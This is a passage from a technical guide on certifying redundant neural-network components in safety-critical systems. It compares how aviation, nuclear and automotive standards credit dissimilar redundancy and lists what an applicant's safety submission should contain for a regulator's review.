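The guide predates modern machine learning and has no separate entry for training data. It does identify the case's main weakness, which is that the networks have no functional or signal diversity. A channel that compared the aircraft's satellite position with a map of holding points would add both, and it could use ordinary code instead of machine learning.

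NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the NRC, turns such a table into a score by comparing a design's mix of differences with those in existing systems. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* warns reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method, and that a score should not be the only reason to accept a design.

The runway sign classifier shows why. If the developer builds the required hardware, the classifier has some diversity of four of the six kinds and could earn a respectable score, but one dirty lens could still make both networks fail. The score adds up the differences between the networks, while a single remaining common cause can be enough to make the system unsafe. The developer can use the six kinds as a checklist but still has to investigate each remaining common cause.

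### Decomposition in cars

Car makers have a rule much like the one in ARP4754A. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D. D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is. Work that needs only ordinary quality management is called QM.

A developer can split one requirement between two independent elements and give each a lower grade. The standard calls this decomposition:

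| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

Suppose emergency braking for pedestrians has an ASIL D requirement. The developer could assign ASIL B to both a camera network and a radar rule. Each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the developer must analyse anything that could make both fail, including a failure in one that causes the other to fail. Integrating the two elements remains subject to ASIL D, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change.

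Regulators do not normally give credit for installing the same software twice, and the case for two neural networks that differ only in their random seeds is hardly better. The case is stronger for combining a neural network that processes camera images with a rule that uses radar data.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network that misses a person in a dark coat may not be malfunctioning. Its code and hardware can work correctly even though its training was inadequate. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such limitations. A developer could therefore satisfy every ISO 26262 condition for decomposition and still have two detectors that miss the same person.

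ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, extends the ideas in both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a learned component, including its data, design, testing and monitoring in use, and treats redundancy as one of several ways to reduce risk. The developer has to combine the evidence into a safety argument. The developer must also still show independence under ISO 26262, so choosing two different architectures does not by itself earn a lower ASIL.

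The three industries give different rewards for dissimilarity, and each keeps some work at the original level:

| Industry | What dissimilarity can earn | What stays at the full standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A lower level for each version | Shared requirements, shared sensors and the monitor |
| Nuclear (US) | No further analysis of the common-cause failure | The main protection system |
| Automotive | A lower ASIL for each element | Integration and hardware failure targets |

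### What to submit, and what a reviewer should check

An applicant should agree on the approach with the regulator before training the final networks, because a late disagreement about independence could force the applicant to start one of them over. Collins opened its discussion with the FAA by sending a short paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the paper described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. An applicant with two networks needs all of this for each one, plus evidence about the pair.

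| Part of the submission | What it should contain | Gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Separate levels for wrong, missing and late outputs | A lower level justified only for wrong outputs |
| Operating conditions | Every condition in the requirements, linked to training and test data | Required distances, weather or light that the data do not cover |
| Shared causes | Everything both versions depend on, including sensors, backbones, libraries, labels and people | A list of differences with no list of what is shared |
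| Data history | Which images the developer used for training, tuning, setting thresholds and final testing | Final test images that influenced an earlier step |
| Joint results | How often both were right, only one was right and both were wrong, for each condition | Accuracy figures for each network alone |
| Monitor | Its level, its threshold, the errors it misses and what happens when it withholds an output | A threshold justified only by availability |
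| Installed system | Results from the actual hardware and compiled software | Results from a desktop computer only |
| Exhaustive test, if any part has one | The input count, proof that no other input can reach the model, the oracle and every result | A complete test of a dataset presented as a complete test of the input space |

A reviewer should ask for each network's answer to every test image as well as the summary results, so that they can recount the joint errors, sort them by condition and try other thresholds. If the applicant can supply only average accuracy, nobody can check the claim that the networks fail on different images.

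The submission also needs a plan for changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects a new impact analysis whenever the hardware or software platform changes, and that earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Retraining one network creates a similar problem. If a developer fixes YOLOv2's errors by adding images from Faster R-CNN's training set, YOLOv2 may become more accurate, but the two networks now share more training data, and the old joint results no longer describe the installed pair. The developer has to repeat the joint test and revise the list of shared causes, even though Faster R-CNN has not changed.
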